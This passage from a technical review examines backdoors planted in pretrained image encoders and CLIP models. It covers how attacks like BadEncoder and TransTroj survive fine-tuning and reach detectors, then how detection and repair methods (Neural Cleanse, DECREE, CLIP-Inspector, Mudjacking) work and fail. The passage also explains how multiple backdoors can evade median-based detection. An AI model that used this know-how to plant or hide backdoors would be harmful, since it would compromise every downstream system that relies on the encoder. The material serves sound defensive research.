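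| NeuBA, VGG-11 | 57.17% | 49.35% | 53.29% | 63.88% | 48.69% | 60.53% |
| NeuBA, ViT-B/16 | 81.95% | 78.19% | 67.91% | 64.92% | 56.30% | 64.98% |
| TransTroj, ResNet-18 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.68% | 98.79% | 99.73% |
| TransTroj, VGG-11 | 99.51% | 100% | 94.03% | 93.95% | 91.47% | 99.07% |
| TransTroj, ViT-B/16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.36% | 99.80% | 100% |

BadEncoder's attack success rate fell below 10% in 13 of 18 cases, while TransTroj's stayed above 91% in all of them. On Caltech 256, NeuBA's rate dropped from 97.33% after the second epoch to 46.32% after the twelfth. TransTroj's largest reported decline was on Caltech 101, from 99.71% after the first epoch to 98.68% after the twentieth.

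Fine-tuning didn't reliably remove BadEncoder either. Its two highest attack success rates, 81.28% and 75.14%, were on Oxford-IIIT Pet, which has only 3,680 training images, compared with 50,000 for each CIFAR dataset. With the same number of epochs, fine-tuning on CIFAR processes about 14 times as many images, so it can change the encoder more. The VGG-11 results fit this explanation fairly well, since success falls as the datasets grow from Oxford-IIIT Pet to Caltech 101, Caltech 256 and GTSRB. The ResNet-18 result on Caltech 101, one of the smaller datasets, doesn't fit, because success was only 1.04%.

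The ViT-B/16 results for BadEncoder are oddly low. A tenth of CIFAR-10's test images belong to the target class, so if fine-tuning had made the trigger harmless, the success rate should be about 10%, as it was on the other two encoders. A rate of 0.09% suggests that the trigger still changed the predictions but produced the wrong class, as with Truck 2. If so, fine-tuning did not erase the backdoor, and the attack may have missed the target class from the start.

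Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the attacks to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier associations as it learns from new data. The customer's images may help preserve the link between an optimised trigger and its target, but not the link between a white square and its target. The same process that keeps real sunflowers together in the feature space may also keep images with an optimised "sunflower" trigger near them.

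Their best evidence for this is the comparison of "sunflower" triggers, shown here for each dataset:

| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 68.84% | 10.94% | 6.29% |
| Faint stripes | 1.43% | 90.61% | 74.69% |
| Random noise | 1.54% | 19.64% | 0.84% |
| Optimised | 100% | 98.68% | 98.79% |

How well a backdoor survives can depend heavily on the customer. The stripes survived far better on Caltech 101 than on CIFAR-100, while the patch did the opposite. Dataset size can't explain both results, so a test on one customer's fine-tuned copy is weak evidence about another's.

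Fine-tuning changes the weights that turn the trigger into a vector, so it can also change the trigger's original similarity to the target class. The experiments suggest that this similarity usually lasts, but Wang and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning leaves it unchanged, because it doesn't depend on the backdoor, is too strong.

TransTroj doesn't test its triggers on a clean encoder, so a customer can't be sure that replacing the backdoored copy with a clean one would fully remove the threat. The triggers might still work once the customer fine-tunes the clean encoder. The customer could check by fine-tuning it on the same data and applying the same trigger.

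The comparison between the attacks is also less even than it appears in the table. Wang and colleagues tested their own method under the conditions they designed it for. Jia and colleagues designed BadEncoder for encoders pretrained without labels and for customers who train only the head. These three encoders were trained on labelled ImageNet images, and the customer fine-tuned the whole model. The comparison doesn't include BadEncoder on frozen copies of the same encoders, so we can't tell which backdoors fine-tuning removed and which were never in the encoders.

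NeuBA originally targeted tasks with two classes, and Wang and colleagues extended it to more. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, the clean ResNet-18 was 60.43% accurate in the NeuBA test and 88.09% accurate in the tests of the other two attacks, so the training set-ups were evidently different. The table is therefore better evidence that TransTroj survives fine-tuning than of how much it outperforms NeuBA.

Like TransTroj, the single backdoor that Jin and colleagues planted survived fine-tuning of the whole model, with an average success rate above 91% on both of their datasets. When Wang and colleagues attacked CLIP, TransTroj succeeded 100% of the time on three datasets with a zero-shot classifier and with a trained head, and at least 98.85% of the time after fine-tuning. A customer who fine-tunes a suspect encoder should therefore test the result rather than assume that fine-tuning removed the backdoor.

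### Which output of CLIP the system uses

A downstream system can use three outputs from CLIP: an image vector, a text vector, and a score for how well the two match. A classifier with a trained head uses only the image vector, while zero-shot classifiers and search engines use the score. *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) uses an audit method called DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation) to examine how much this choice matters. The method keeps a backdoored CLIP model fixed and changes only how a system uses it.

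In a reproduction of BadEncoder on CLIP with "airplane" as the target, the attack succeeded 99.96% of the time when a classifier reused the image vectors and 99.98% of the time in zero-shot classification. It succeeded only 0.01% of the time in image–text retrieval, which ranks images or texts by how well they match a query. The classification results alone are therefore a poor guide to the risk for a search engine.

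Xiang and colleagues test which half of CLIP carries a backdoor by combining the image and text encoders of a clean and a backdoored model in all four possible ways. If attack success is high whenever the backdoored image encoder is present, the backdoor is in the image encoder. The table gives results for three attacks, including BadTextTower, their own attack on the text encoder, and one that poisons CLIP's training pairs.

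| Attack | Both halves clean | Only image half backdoored | Only text half backdoored | Both halves backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 9.88% | 99.98% | 9.88% | 99.98% |
| Poisoned training pairs | 9.91% | 99.99% | 9.94% | 100% |
| BadTextTower | 0.10% | 0.10% | 99.10% | 99.10% |

The BadEncoder row is mainly a check that the method works, because that attack never changes the text encoder. The second row is more informative because training on poisoned pairs could have put the backdoor in either encoder or made it depend on both. The image encoder alone was enough for the attack to work. A customer who pairs a suspect image encoder with a trusted text encoder would not be protected from either attack.

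BadTextTower's trigger is the string "xbtd", which makes a query about automobiles behave like a query about airplanes. In a search of 5,000 captioned photographs, adding the string made a target rank first 52.5 percentage points more often. A system that used only the image vectors was almost unaffected, with an attack success rate of 0.17%.

BadEncoder's retrieval result doesn't prove that search is safe. Zero-shot classification is a small search, with an image as the query and the class sentences as candidates, and the trigger almost always worked there. A triggered image used to search a larger set of captions should also come close to those about airplanes. The very low retrieval figure would be easier to explain if the trigger was not in the images being matched, or if success required one particular item to rank first. Xiang and colleagues define the retrieval test as allowing a trigger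 in either the image or the text, which doesn't settle whether either explanation is right.

Further retrieval tests on COCO photographs used the text string as the trigger, and BadEncoder's success didn't change. This is unsurprising, because its text encoder had never learned the string. These tests don't cover the risk that someone uploads triggered images to the collection being searched. The backdoored encoder would place those images near "airplane", so they could appear when other people search for airplanes.

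The audit covers one size of CLIP and mostly CIFAR-10 images, with a single target per model. Its results are a reason to test each downstream use separately, but its figures may not hold for larger models or for encoders with several backdoors.

### Object detection and segmentation

A detector draws a box around each object in an image and names the object. A segmentation model also marks each object's pixels. Developers often build both on an encoder pretrained for classification. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* whether a backdoor in such an encoder could survive the change of task. Their attack succeeds if the detector draws a box around the trigger and labels it with the target class, such as "banana".

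In one experiment, a ResNet-50 encoder was pretrained on poisoned labelled ImageNet data and frozen, and a detector was then trained on it. The older attacks in the table worked almost perfectly in classification but mostly failed in detection.

| Attack | Share of data poisoned | Success in classification | Success in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 10% | 99.99% | 0.03% |
| Blended | 10% | 99.99% | 9.37% |
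| WaNet | 10% | 96.44% | 0.00% |
| Pre-trained Trojan | 0.1% | 100% | 88.20% |

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. Different tasks rely on different high-level features, so a detector may ignore a pattern that a classifier learned to use. The older attacks also train on photographs with the trigger pasted on, which associates the target with the whole scene more than with the trigger. This is enough for a classifier that assigns one label to the entire image, but a detector has to recognise the trigger as a separate object.

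The attack by Liu and colleagues addresses both problems. A second network uses 40 example images to give the trigger the colours and textures of the target class, because different vision tasks share these simple features. The attacker then places the trigger alone on a white background and labels the image "banana". When Liu and colleagues pasted the same trigger onto ordinary photographs instead, detection success fell from 88.20% to 20.35%. In an experiment with zebras, using 5 example images instead of 40 lowered detection success from 91.40% to 14.80%.

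On COCO, the attack's success rate in object detection ranged from 86.64% for "zebra" to 99.00% for "banana". In segmentation, it ranged from 88.90% to 99.60% for the same two classes.

Success was much lower when the encoder had learned without labels. On Google's SimCLR encoder, the attack succeeded 98.38% of the time in classification and 37.60% in detection, while BadEncoder succeeded 73.71% of the time in classification and 0.40% in detection. BadEncoder's objective probably contributes to its low success in detection, because it matches a single vector for the whole image, whereas detectors typically use features from many regions. A BadEncoder-style backdoor that works in every classifier on a shared backbone may therefore have no effect in a detector that uses the same backbone.

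The detection results also depended on freezing the encoder. When Liu and colleagues retrained between one and three of the ResNet-50's five stages, the attack's success rate fell from 88.20% to below 20% within six epochs. In a more distant task, locating cars in three dimensions, the success rate reached only 11.86% with one detector and 10.40% with another. The backdoored encoders also made both detectors less accurate on clean images.

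Triggers that resemble the target need a clean-model baseline, as one of their controls shows. On a clean ViTAEv2-B, a vision transformer, the banana-textured trigger produced "banana" 100% of the time in classification. In detection, it succeeded 0.70% of the time on the clean model and 52.90% on the backdoored one. The attack on the detector therefore depended on the backdoor, but the classifier was vulnerable without it. The missing control for TransTroj matters more as a result, because that attack also designs its triggers to resemble the target class.

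### One encoder, three customers

As a made-up example, an image encoder contains three backdoors. A white patch targets "stop sign", a green patch targets "dog", and a faint optimised trigger targets "truck". The attacker planted the patches with BadEncoder's method and the faint trigger with TransTroj's. Three customers download the encoder:

- Customer A freezes it and trains a head on street photographs. The head recognises the reference images for "stop sign" and "truck" but labels the dog reference "cat".
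- Customer B fine-tunes the whole encoder on 50,000 images of road signs and vehicles. The task has no class for dogs.
- Customer C freezes it and trains an object detector for all three classes.

| Backdoor | Customer A: trained head | Customer B: fine-tuned encoder | Customer C: object detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patch, "stop sign" | Live | Probably not live | Probably not live |
| Green patch, "dog" | Not live; produces "cat" | Not live; no such class | Probably not live |
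| Optimised trigger, "truck" | Live | Probably live | Unknown |

The entries for Customer A follow from the tests on frozen encoders, where success was near 99% when the head classified the reference correctly. For Customer B, the closest evidence is that BadEncoder succeeded less than 10% of the time on GTSRB and both CIFAR datasets, while TransTroj succeeded more than 91% of the time on all six tasks. If B had only a few thousand training images, the white patch might well survive, as BadEncoder did on Oxford-IIIT Pet.

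For Customer C, BadEncoder's 0.40% attack success rate in detection suggests that the patches will fail. That result comes from one encoder and one target, so C should still test them. Studies of TransTroj covered only classification, so the last entry is unknown.

The table can change while the encoder stays the same. If Customer A retrains the head with better photographs of dogs, the head may start to classify the dog reference correctly. The encoder already gives images with the green patch nearly the same vector as that reference, so the "dog" backdoor would then work.

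## Testing an encoder for more than one backdoor

A customer doesn't know which backdoors an encoder contains, so they have to test for them. Which test to use depends on whether they have the encoder alone, a finished classifier, the pretraining data, or the images that arrive once the system is running.

Most of these tests are meant to find out whether a model contains any backdoor at all. Some flag a class because it looks unusual next to the others, but a backdoored class stops looking unusual if many classes have backdoors. Others find one trigger and then stop, which leaves the rest in place.

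### The encoder alone

To use MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), a tester trains many small models, some clean and some with backdoors, and then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their outputs. Jia and colleagues adapted it to image encoders and measured an accuracy of 0.52, about the same as guessing. Even an accurate version would give only a yes or no for the whole encoder. It would also depend on the backdoors in the training models resembling the real attack, so a tester who trained the classifier on encoders with one trigger each couldn't assume that it works on an encoder with five.

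DECREE, which Feng and colleagues published in 2023, searches for the trigger and needs no labels. The tester adds one pattern to a varied set of images and adjusts it by gradient descent until the encoder gives all of them nearly the same feature vector, while keeping the pattern as small as possible. The pattern has to cover much of the image if the encoder is clean, but a small patch can be enough if it is backdoored, because the attacker trained the encoder to ignore everything else when the patch is present. An unusually small pattern therefore suggests a backdoor. The search uses part of the encoder's training data, as *BackdoorIDS* points out, and a customer who downloads an encoder often doesn't have any.

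Extra triggers shouldn't hide one another from this search, because it doesn't compare classes. If an encoder has five patch triggers, finding any one of the five small patterns is enough to raise an alarm. This follows from the procedure and isn't an experimental result. The assumption that triggers are small matters more. TransTroj's triggers change every pixel slightly, so patch size may be the wrong thing to measure. If an encoder passes, the search found no small pattern with this effect, but the encoder may still have a backdoor.

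There is some evidence that DECREE's performance depends heavily on the attack. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, used DECREE as a baseline for detecting images that contain triggers, which is a different task from judging whether an encoder has a backdoor. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.5 for guessing if half the images contain triggers. DECREE scored 0.95 on a CLIP model with poisoned training pairs but 0.48 on BadEncoder.

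### A finished classifier

Once a classifier has named classes, a tester can search for a trigger for each one. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign other images to that class. A clean class usually needs a large patch, but a class with a backdoor may need only a small one because the attacker has already created a shortcut to it.

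To decide what counts as small, the method compares the classes with one another. If $m_c$ is the size of the patch for class $c$, its anomaly score is

$$a_c = \frac{|m_c - \operatorname{median}(m)|}{1.4826 \times \operatorname{median}_k |m_k - \operatorname{median}(m)|}$$

The denominator is the typical distance from the median, and the constant puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation. The tester raises an alarm if a class has a score above 2 and a patch smaller than the median.

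Jia and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on three classifiers built on BadEncoder's encoders. The scores were 1.940, 1.340 and 1.251, all below the alarm level, so it missed all three. The first score is close to that level, but lowering the level would also flag more clean classes. If each classifier had only one target, as in most of their experiments, other backdoored classes can't explain the failure. The trigger's size is a more likely cause. BadEncoder's white square is fairly large, and the search may find patches of a similar size for clean classes.

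Several targets in one classifier create a separate problem. Suppose a task has ten classes, and clean classes need patches of 90 to 110 pixels while backdoored classes need patches of 18 to 22. The table gives the highest score among the backdoored classes as their number grows.

| Backdoored classes | Patch sizes, in order | Median size | Highest score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 90, 92, 95, 96, 102, 104, 105, 108, 110 | 99 | 8.2 | Yes |
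| 2 | 18, 20, 90, 95, 96, 102, 104, 105, 108, 110 | 99 | 7.3 | Yes |
| 3 | 18, 20, 22, 90, 95, 96, 102, 104, 105, 110 | 95.5 | 5.8 | Yes |
| 4 | 18, 19, 20, 22, 90, 95, 102, 104, 105, 110 | 92.5 | 3.3 | Yes |
| 5 | 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 90, 95, 102, 105, 110 | 56 | 0.7 | No |

With five backdoors, the median falls in the gap between the two groups. Every class is then at least 34 pixels from the median, so a distance of 38 is ordinary and the score fails, even though the five small patches are as easy to see in the list as before. A tester should therefore look at the patch sizes themselves, preferably next to those from a classifier built on a trusted encoder.

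The scores fall slowly up to four backdoors because a minority of unusual values has little effect on a median. Three targets among STL10's ten classes therefore don't necessarily defeat the test by themselves. But the test can't work on a task with two classes, because both patch sizes are always equally far from their median, so both scores are 0.67 whatever the sizes are.

When several tasks share an encoder, the tester has to repeat the search for every classifier head. If an attacker has one target in each of five tasks, the search may find only one small patch per head, which would make the crowding problem less severe. But a trigger meant for one task can also cause inputs to be classified as particular classes in the other four, so the search may find more small patches in a head than its task has targets.

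In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) also search class by class, but for a faint change to the whole image. They optimise this change on 1,000 unlabelled images that don't belong to any of the classes, and limit it to 4 per pixel on the scale from 0 to 255. For each class, they try to raise the model's score for that class above its strongest competitor. A search of only 32 steps usually succeeds if there is a backdoor and fails if there isn't.

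They then measure how often the reconstructed trigger works on other images and how low the loss was during the search. They convert both measurements to z-scores, the number of standard deviations each value is from the average over all classes. A class's score is its z-score for success minus its z-score for loss. The researchers standardise these scores again and raise an alarm if the highest reaches 2.

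The test covered 50 models, 10 clean and 40 with one backdoor each, and classified 47 correctly. This 94% accuracy is a weak measure because calling every model backdoored would have got 40 right. A better measure is the chance that a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one, which was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse identified 4 of the 40 target classes and wrongly flagged 140 clean classes. It was at a disadvantage because it looks for patches, and most of these triggers were faint or spread over the whole image.

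These results are less informative about encoders than the name suggests. In the main experiment, both of CLIP's encoders were clean, and the backdoor was in a small added network that adjusts the class descriptions for each image. In a separate check, Jindal and colleagues put backdoors into the image encoder using three different patterns and detected all of them, with reconstructed triggers that worked 98.75%, 96.88% and 62.4% of the time. This is encouraging, but the test was very small, and each encoder had one target.

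Their scoring should be more sensitive to extra targets than that of Neural Cleanse, because unusual values affect an average more than a median. Suppose $k$ of $n$ classes have equally strong backdoors and the remaining classes are all alike. Each backdoored class then has a standardised score of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

With 50 classes, this score is 7 for one backdoor, 2 for ten and 1.88 for eleven. With ten classes, it is 3 for one backdoor, 2 for two and 1.53 for three. The alarm would fail once more than a fifth of the classes had backdoors. The paper reports scores as high as 13.32, which is impossible for a standardised score among 50 classes, so the researchers may have reported scores from before the last step. If they also applied the alarm level to those earlier scores, the limit would be half the classes.

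Using the raw measurements avoids this problem too. On Caltech 101, reconstructed triggers for backdoored classes worked between 73% and 99% of the time, while the best one for any class of the clean model worked about 34% of the time. A tester could check each class against a fixed threshold between 34% and 73%, which doesn't require backdoors to be rare. The tester would have to set the threshold using clean models for the same task, because a trigger can more easily make a model confuse classes that are already hard to tell apart. All three of CLIP-Inspector's errors were on datasets with such classes, including aircraft models and textures.

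A passing result applies only to the classes the tester searched. The researchers gave the method up to 50 candidate classes, always including the real target. A company that tests its traffic-sign classes learns little about a backdoor meant for someone else's digit classifier. A scan of 50 classes takes less than an hour on one A100 graphics processor, so at the same speed ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take most of a day.

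### After the first trigger

Finding one convincing trigger is enough to reject an encoder. A tester needs to search for more if someone wants to keep using the encoder or has to tell several teams which of their classes an attacker could reach.

A class-by-class search can reveal several targets in one run if the tester keeps every high score, not just the highest. But it produces only one trigger per class. A patch reconstructed for "stop sign" may not match the attacker's, and other patterns may have the same effect.

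A search without labels is more limited because each run ends with one pattern. The tester can repeat it from different random starts, or penalize feature vectors similar to those found in earlier runs. If five triggers were equally easy to find, finding all of them would take an average of 11.4 runs from random starts. If one of them turned up in only 2% of runs, 50 runs would have a 36% chance of missing it. The search has no natural stopping point, so a report should give the number of runs and not claim that the list of triggers is complete.

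Testers also have to run each pattern found by such a search through every head, as in the trigger-by-task table described earlier, because they can't tell from the encoder alone which classes the pattern produces.

### The pretraining data

Someone who trains an encoder on images from the internet can inspect those images before using the encoder. In *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023) developed PoisonCAM, a method of doing this for data-level attacks that add a small patch to images of the target class.

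To use PoisonCAM, the developer first trains an encoder on the suspect data and groups images with similar feature vectors into clusters. PoisonCAM then covers random parts of each image. If covering one area moves the image to another cluster, that area may contain a trigger. PoisonCAM pastes the suspected area onto a fixed set of other images and counts how many change cluster. A real trigger should move many of them, while an ordinary feature such as a dog's ear should move few. The areas that moved the most images are used to train a classifier that looks for the same patterns in the whole dataset. The developer then deletes the images the classifier flags and trains a new encoder.

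PatchSearch, an earlier method, is similar but locates the suspected area with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. In one test, images with triggers made up 0.5% of ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. Of the 100 areas PatchSearch ranked highest, 3% contained the trigger, compared with 96% for PoisonCAM. The next table covers ten single-target attacks at the same 0.5% rate.

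| Measurement | No defence | PatchSearch | PoisonCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average of ten targets | 38.8% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Attack success, "laptop" | 52.4% | 24.5% | 2.4% |
| Attack success, "pirate ship" | 22.2% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Accuracy on clean images, average | 69.3% | 66.9% | 69.7% |

PatchSearch's average is low, but it did badly on two targets. It also deleted far more clean data than PoisonCAM. Only 5.4% of the images PatchSearch flagged were poisoned, so it threw away about 17 clean images for each poisoned one. Of the images PoisonCAM flagged, 49.3% were poisoned, so it threw away about one clean image for each poisoned one.

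Qian and colleagues also tested datasets with two and three targets, which few other detection studies have done. The single-target averages above can't substitute for those tests. An average over two or three triggers could also be low even if one trigger still worked, so the useful figure is each trigger's success rate after the clean-up.

Having several triggers could cause trouble at the ranking step. The early steps examine images one by one and don't assume a single target, but in the ranking a stronger trigger could keep a weaker one out of the highest scores. If one trigger moves 95% of the test images to another cluster and a second moves 40%, the top of the list might contain only the first, and the classifier would have no examples of the second to learn from.

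Differences of this size are realistic. With the same share of poisoned images and no defence, attacks on ImageNet-100 succeeded 63.9% of the time for "rottweiler" and 9.3% for "pickup truck". A developer could repeat the whole procedure on the cleaned data until it finds nothing more, but each repetition requires training another encoder.

Examples of a trigger matter because PatchSearch relies heavily on its classifier. In their work on DEFUSE, Chen and colleagues also tested PatchSearch and found that the classifier raised the share of poisoned images it caught from 23.1% to 98.3%. This is an impressive improvement for a trigger that appeared among the examples, but it gives no reason to expect the same for one that didn't.

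A clean dataset proves nothing about a downloaded file, because attacks such as BadEncoder and TransTroj change the weights after pretraining.

### Incoming images

The remaining tests examine each incoming image without changing the encoder. Four methods from 2026 use different signs that something is wrong.

*BackdoorIDS* divides an image into 256 squares, masks them in random order until three quarters are covered, and records the encoder's feature vector after each step. For an ordinary image, the vector changes gradually. If the image contains a trigger, the vector hardly changes at first, because the rest of the image has little effect on it, and then jumps when the mask has covered enough of the trigger. The method groups the vectors by similarity and flags the image if there is more than one group.

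In tests with five attacks, it flagged between 82.75% and 97.00% of triggered images, but also between 17.38% and 28.38% of clean ones. In the BadEncoder test, 1,302 of 26,032 house-number images had triggers. At the measured rates, it would have flagged about 1,247 triggered images and 4,298 clean ones, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged images had a trigger. In a real system, triggers would probably be much rarer than one image in twenty, so almost every alarm would be false. With CLIP, larger squares reduced false alarms from 25.76% to 6.67%, but detection also fell from 95.84% to 86.4%.

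DEFUSE tries to recreate an image from the suspect encoder's feature vector. Chen and colleagues adapt an existing image generator to take this vector as input, then use DINOv2, a separate encoder, to compare the new picture with the original. A clean photograph of a dog should produce another picture of a dog, perhaps in a different pose. If the photograph has a trigger for "banana", the generator may draw a banana, and the low similarity between the two pictures reveals the trigger.

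The area under DEFUSE's precision–recall curve ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 for seven attacks and was 0.89 for BadEncoder. In a harder test, where only 1% of the images had triggers and the defender could remove at most 10% of the images, DEFUSE worked only against the attack that poisons CLIP's training pairs. The targets were "banana" and "lorikeet", which look unlike most photographs. It is unclear whether DEFUSE would detect a trigger that changes one speed limit into another, since the recreated sign might look much like the original.

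The Platonic Defense compares a suspect encoder with two trusted ones. Chen and colleagues pass each image through all three and use a small network to judge whether the three feature vectors could have come from the same image. They train this network on clean images, using vectors from different images as counterexamples. If the trusted encoders place a photograph among dogs and the suspect places it among bananas, the network should give the combination a poor score. A related network can replace the suspect vector with one that fits the other two.

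With this replacement, average attack success over seven attacks on image-only encoders fell from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.60% to 66.49%, and accuracy on clean images was 77.47%, slightly higher than without the defence. For two attacks on CLIP, success fell to zero. These are the best results of the four methods, but the defence needs trustworthy encoders for comparison. When the researchers let the attack affect one of four reference encoders, success stayed at zero in three cases and reached 25.7% in the fourth. A customer who already has two good encoders they trust may also not need the suspect one.

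*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes CLIPGuard, a method that tries to locate the trigger in an image and remove it. CLIPGuard masks one cell of a grid at a time to find which cells change CLIP's feature vector most. It then outlines the objects or patches in those areas and fills in each one with plausible background. If filling in a region changes the vector a great deal and makes the image less similar to the labels CLIP first chose, CLIPGuard treats the region as a trigger and keeps the repaired version.

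CLIPGuard reports attack success as low as 1.05% and clean accuracy as high as 86.34%. Both are best cases from a study of two ten-class datasets and seven types of trigger, so they don't describe typical performance. CLIPGuard also stores the triggers it has removed, which speeds up the search when the same pattern appears again but doesn't help it find a second trigger for the first time.

None of the four papers includes a multi-target encoder among its main experiments. *BackdoorIDS* uses one trigger and one target for each encoder, *DEFUSE* uses one target label for each type of encoder, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy fix one label for each dataset and attack. *The Platonic Defense* describes an attacker with one trigger and one target class.

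These methods should still cope better with several targets than Neural Cleanse does. They compare an image with a masked, recreated or repaired version of itself, or with another encoder's vector for it, without relying on one class looking unusual among the others. If a photograph of a dog contains the "banana" trigger, the mismatch between dog and banana is the same whether the encoder has one other backdoor or fifty.

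They also suit a shared backbone. *BackdoorIDS*, *DEFUSE* and *The Platonic Defense* work on the feature vector before any head receives it, so one check can cover every classifier, including those for tasks the tester doesn't know about. CLIPGuard is less general because it also uses the labels of a particular task.

The number of triggers could still matter indirectly. If an encoder has several backdoors, some may be weaker than others, and weaker triggers may be harder to detect. *BackdoorIDS* found a similar pattern with a single trigger. In its test of Drupe, an attack that makes triggered images harder to distinguish by their vectors, the trigger worked on 89.51% of the images that the method caught but only 48.98% of those it missed. Slightly more than half of the misses were therefore harmless.

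A multi-target test should therefore report the detection rate for each trigger. It should also include images with two triggers, which none of the four papers covers in its main experiments. A pass applies only to the image tested, so an encoder can process a million ordinary photographs without an alarm and still contain every backdoor the attacker inserted.

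## Repairing or replacing an encoder that several classifiers share

An organisation that finds one backdoor in a shared encoder can replace the encoder, repair its weights, or keep it and filter incoming images. The choice affects every classifier built on the encoder, and it depends largely on what other backdoors the encoder may contain. An attacker who planted one trigger–target pair could have planted several with little extra work, as Jia and colleagues did for three tasks.

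### One flaw behind several classifiers

In *Mudjacking*, Liu, Reiter and Gong (2024) compare a backdoored encoder to an insecure operating system, because every application built on it has the same weakness. This is true however carefully each team trained its own classifier.

The classifiers also tend to fail on the same images, so a second classifier on the same encoder is a poor safeguard against a backdoor. Suppose two such classifiers check the same image, and each is normally wrong 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of images. If a trigger makes the first wrong on 95% of images and the second on 91%, those shares add up to 186%, so both must be wrong on at least 86% of triggered images.

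A team won't detect any of this with its usual accuracy test, because the test images contain no triggers. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, a BadEncoder attack on STL10, the classifier correctly classified 76.46% of clean images but only 0.10% of triggered ones.

### Why repairing one head is not enough

The team that discovers the backdoor may want to retrain its own head and leave the encoder unchanged. Liu and colleagues tested this, starting from a single misclassified image. Their measurements include accuracy on triggered images, which is the share classified correctly. The two trigger columns exclude images of the target class.

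| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.46% | 99.82% | 0.10% |
| Head trained further on its own data plus the reported image | 76.54% | 0.44% | 11.14% |
| Head trained further on images with the exact trigger and correct labels | 76.31% | 3.47% | 58.91% |
| Encoder repaired with Mudjacking | 76.59% | 2.39% | 73.38% |

In the second row, the head probably just moved the triggered images from "truck" to the class of the reported image, which would lower the attack success rate while leaving most of them misclassified. STL10 has ten equally common classes, so if the target class is excluded, a head that assigned every triggered image to one of the other nine would be right one ninth of the time, or 11.11%. The encoder still gave the triggered images nearly the same vector, so the head could only change which class it assigned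 to that vector.

In the third row, a head trained on the exact trigger recovered much of the lost accuracy, which shows that the vectors retained some information about the original photographs. Training a head this way requires knowing the trigger and does nothing about other triggers, and every team would have to do it for its own head.

### Replacing the encoder

Replacing the encoder is the only option that removes every backdoor in the old weights, including those nobody has found. It works only if the new encoder is trustworthy, so another download from the same supplier may not help. Each team normally has to retrain its classifier head, because a different encoder gives the same image a different vector. Teams that run search systems also have to recompute any stored vectors.

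Replacing the encoder may take much less work if the attacker modified a copy of a public encoder and the organisation can get the original. BadEncoder's clean-image term keeps the vectors of ordinary images close to the original encoder's, so existing heads might work on the original with little or no retraining. This is a deduction from the objective and would need testing. The term uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, so a head that is sensitive to length could still need adjustment.

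A TransTroj-style trigger might still work on a clean encoder, so the organisation should try any known trigger on the new system too.

### Mudjacking: repair from a reported image

Mudjacking repairs the encoder after a customer reports a misclassified image, $x_b$. The customer also sends a correctly classified reference image, $x_r$, from the same true class. For example, $x_b$ could be an image of a dog with a white square that the classifier classifies as a truck, and $x_r$ an ordinary image of a dog. The provider doesn't need the customer's classifier head or labels.

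First, the provider must find the trigger in $x_b$. Mudjacking covers one part of the image at a time and measures how much this reduces the difference between the vectors for $x_b$ and $x_r$. It uses these measurements to score each pixel, and a clustering algorithm then divides the pixels into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. The high-scoring group is the estimated trigger, $t_b$.

The provider then trains a repaired encoder $h'$, starting from the backdoored encoder $h$. With $s$ as cosine similarity and $V$ as a set of clean, unlabelled images plus $x_r$, the training minimises the sum of three terms:

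$$L_e = -s\big(h'(x_b), h'(x_r)\big)$$

$$L_l = -\operatorname{mean}_{x \in V}\, s\big(h(x), h'(x)\big)$$

$$L_g = -\operatorname{mean}_{x \in V}\, s\big(h'(x \oplus t_b), h'(x)\big)$$

The effectiveness loss $L_e$ brings the reported image back to its own class. The locality loss $L_l$ keeps the embeddings of clean images where they were, as BadEncoder's clean-image term does. The generalizability loss $L_g$ trains the encoder to ignore the trigger on any image by matching each triggered image to its own clean version.

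The generalizability loss does the most to suppress the backdoor. Without it, the trigger still succeeded 26.49% of the time. Without the effectiveness loss, the trigger succeeded only 2.65% of the time, but the classifier still misclassified the reported image. Without the locality loss, clean accuracy fell to 48.50%.

The repair needs far less data than pretraining. For a backdoored CLIP encoder, Liu and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet images, equal to 0.0125% of the number of image-text pairs in CLIP's training set. The attack's success rate on STL10 fell from 99.92% to 0.42%, and accuracy fell from 96.70% to 95.65%. Customers may have to retrain their classifiers because the repaired encoder produces slightly different vectors.

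Mudjacking works poorly when it can't isolate the trigger. When the trigger was a faint pattern over the whole image, Mudjacking reduced the attack's success rate only from 83.14% to 59.82%. When the researchers supplied the exact pattern, the rate fell to 7.35%. An organisation that suspects TransTroj-style triggers therefore can't rely on a customer's report alone.

### Repairing one of two triggers

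Liu and colleagues also repaired an encoder with two triggers, a blue square and a red one. For each test image, they chose one of the squares at random and put it in a random position. They used a version of Mudjacking that also varies the position of the estimated trigger during training.

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate, both triggers pooled | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
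| Before repair | 76.46% | 97.31% | 0.21% |
| After a report of the blue trigger | 76.07% | 38.42% | 35.23% |
| After a report of the red trigger | 75.16% | 2.32% | 70.48% |

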